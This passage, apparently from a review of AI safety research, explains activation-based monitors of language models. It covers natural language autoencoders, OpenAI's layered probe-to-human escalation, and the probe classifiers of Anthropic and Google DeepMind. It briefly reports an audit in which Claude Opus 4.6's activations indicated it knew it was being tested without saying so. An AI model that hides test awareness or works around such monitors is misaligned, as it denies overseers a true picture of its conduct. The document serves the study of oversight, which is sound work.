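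According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because written reasoning may become less informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

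Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. An investigator can check a description, whereas an anomaly score only ranks cases. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

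Activation probes serve instead as a first filter that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places them at the bottom of a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of models. The probes examine every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious up to a reviewing model, followed by an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people. This suits a detector with many false alarms, because most of the false alarms never reach a person.

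*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares similar systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built against misuse. In both, a language model examines what the probes flag. Anthropic's probes read all layers and cover both the request and the answer, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer and cover only the request. Anthropic's system targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's targets cyberattacks. These differences mean that their results can't show which choice of layers is better.

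All these probes are trained classifiers, so their success is little evidence of how well detectors that learn only from normal data would work. An anomaly detector could run beside them on the same activations and pass on cases unlike anything in the probes' training data. To be worth adding, it would have to find failures that the probes miss without sending the reviewing model too many harmless conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.
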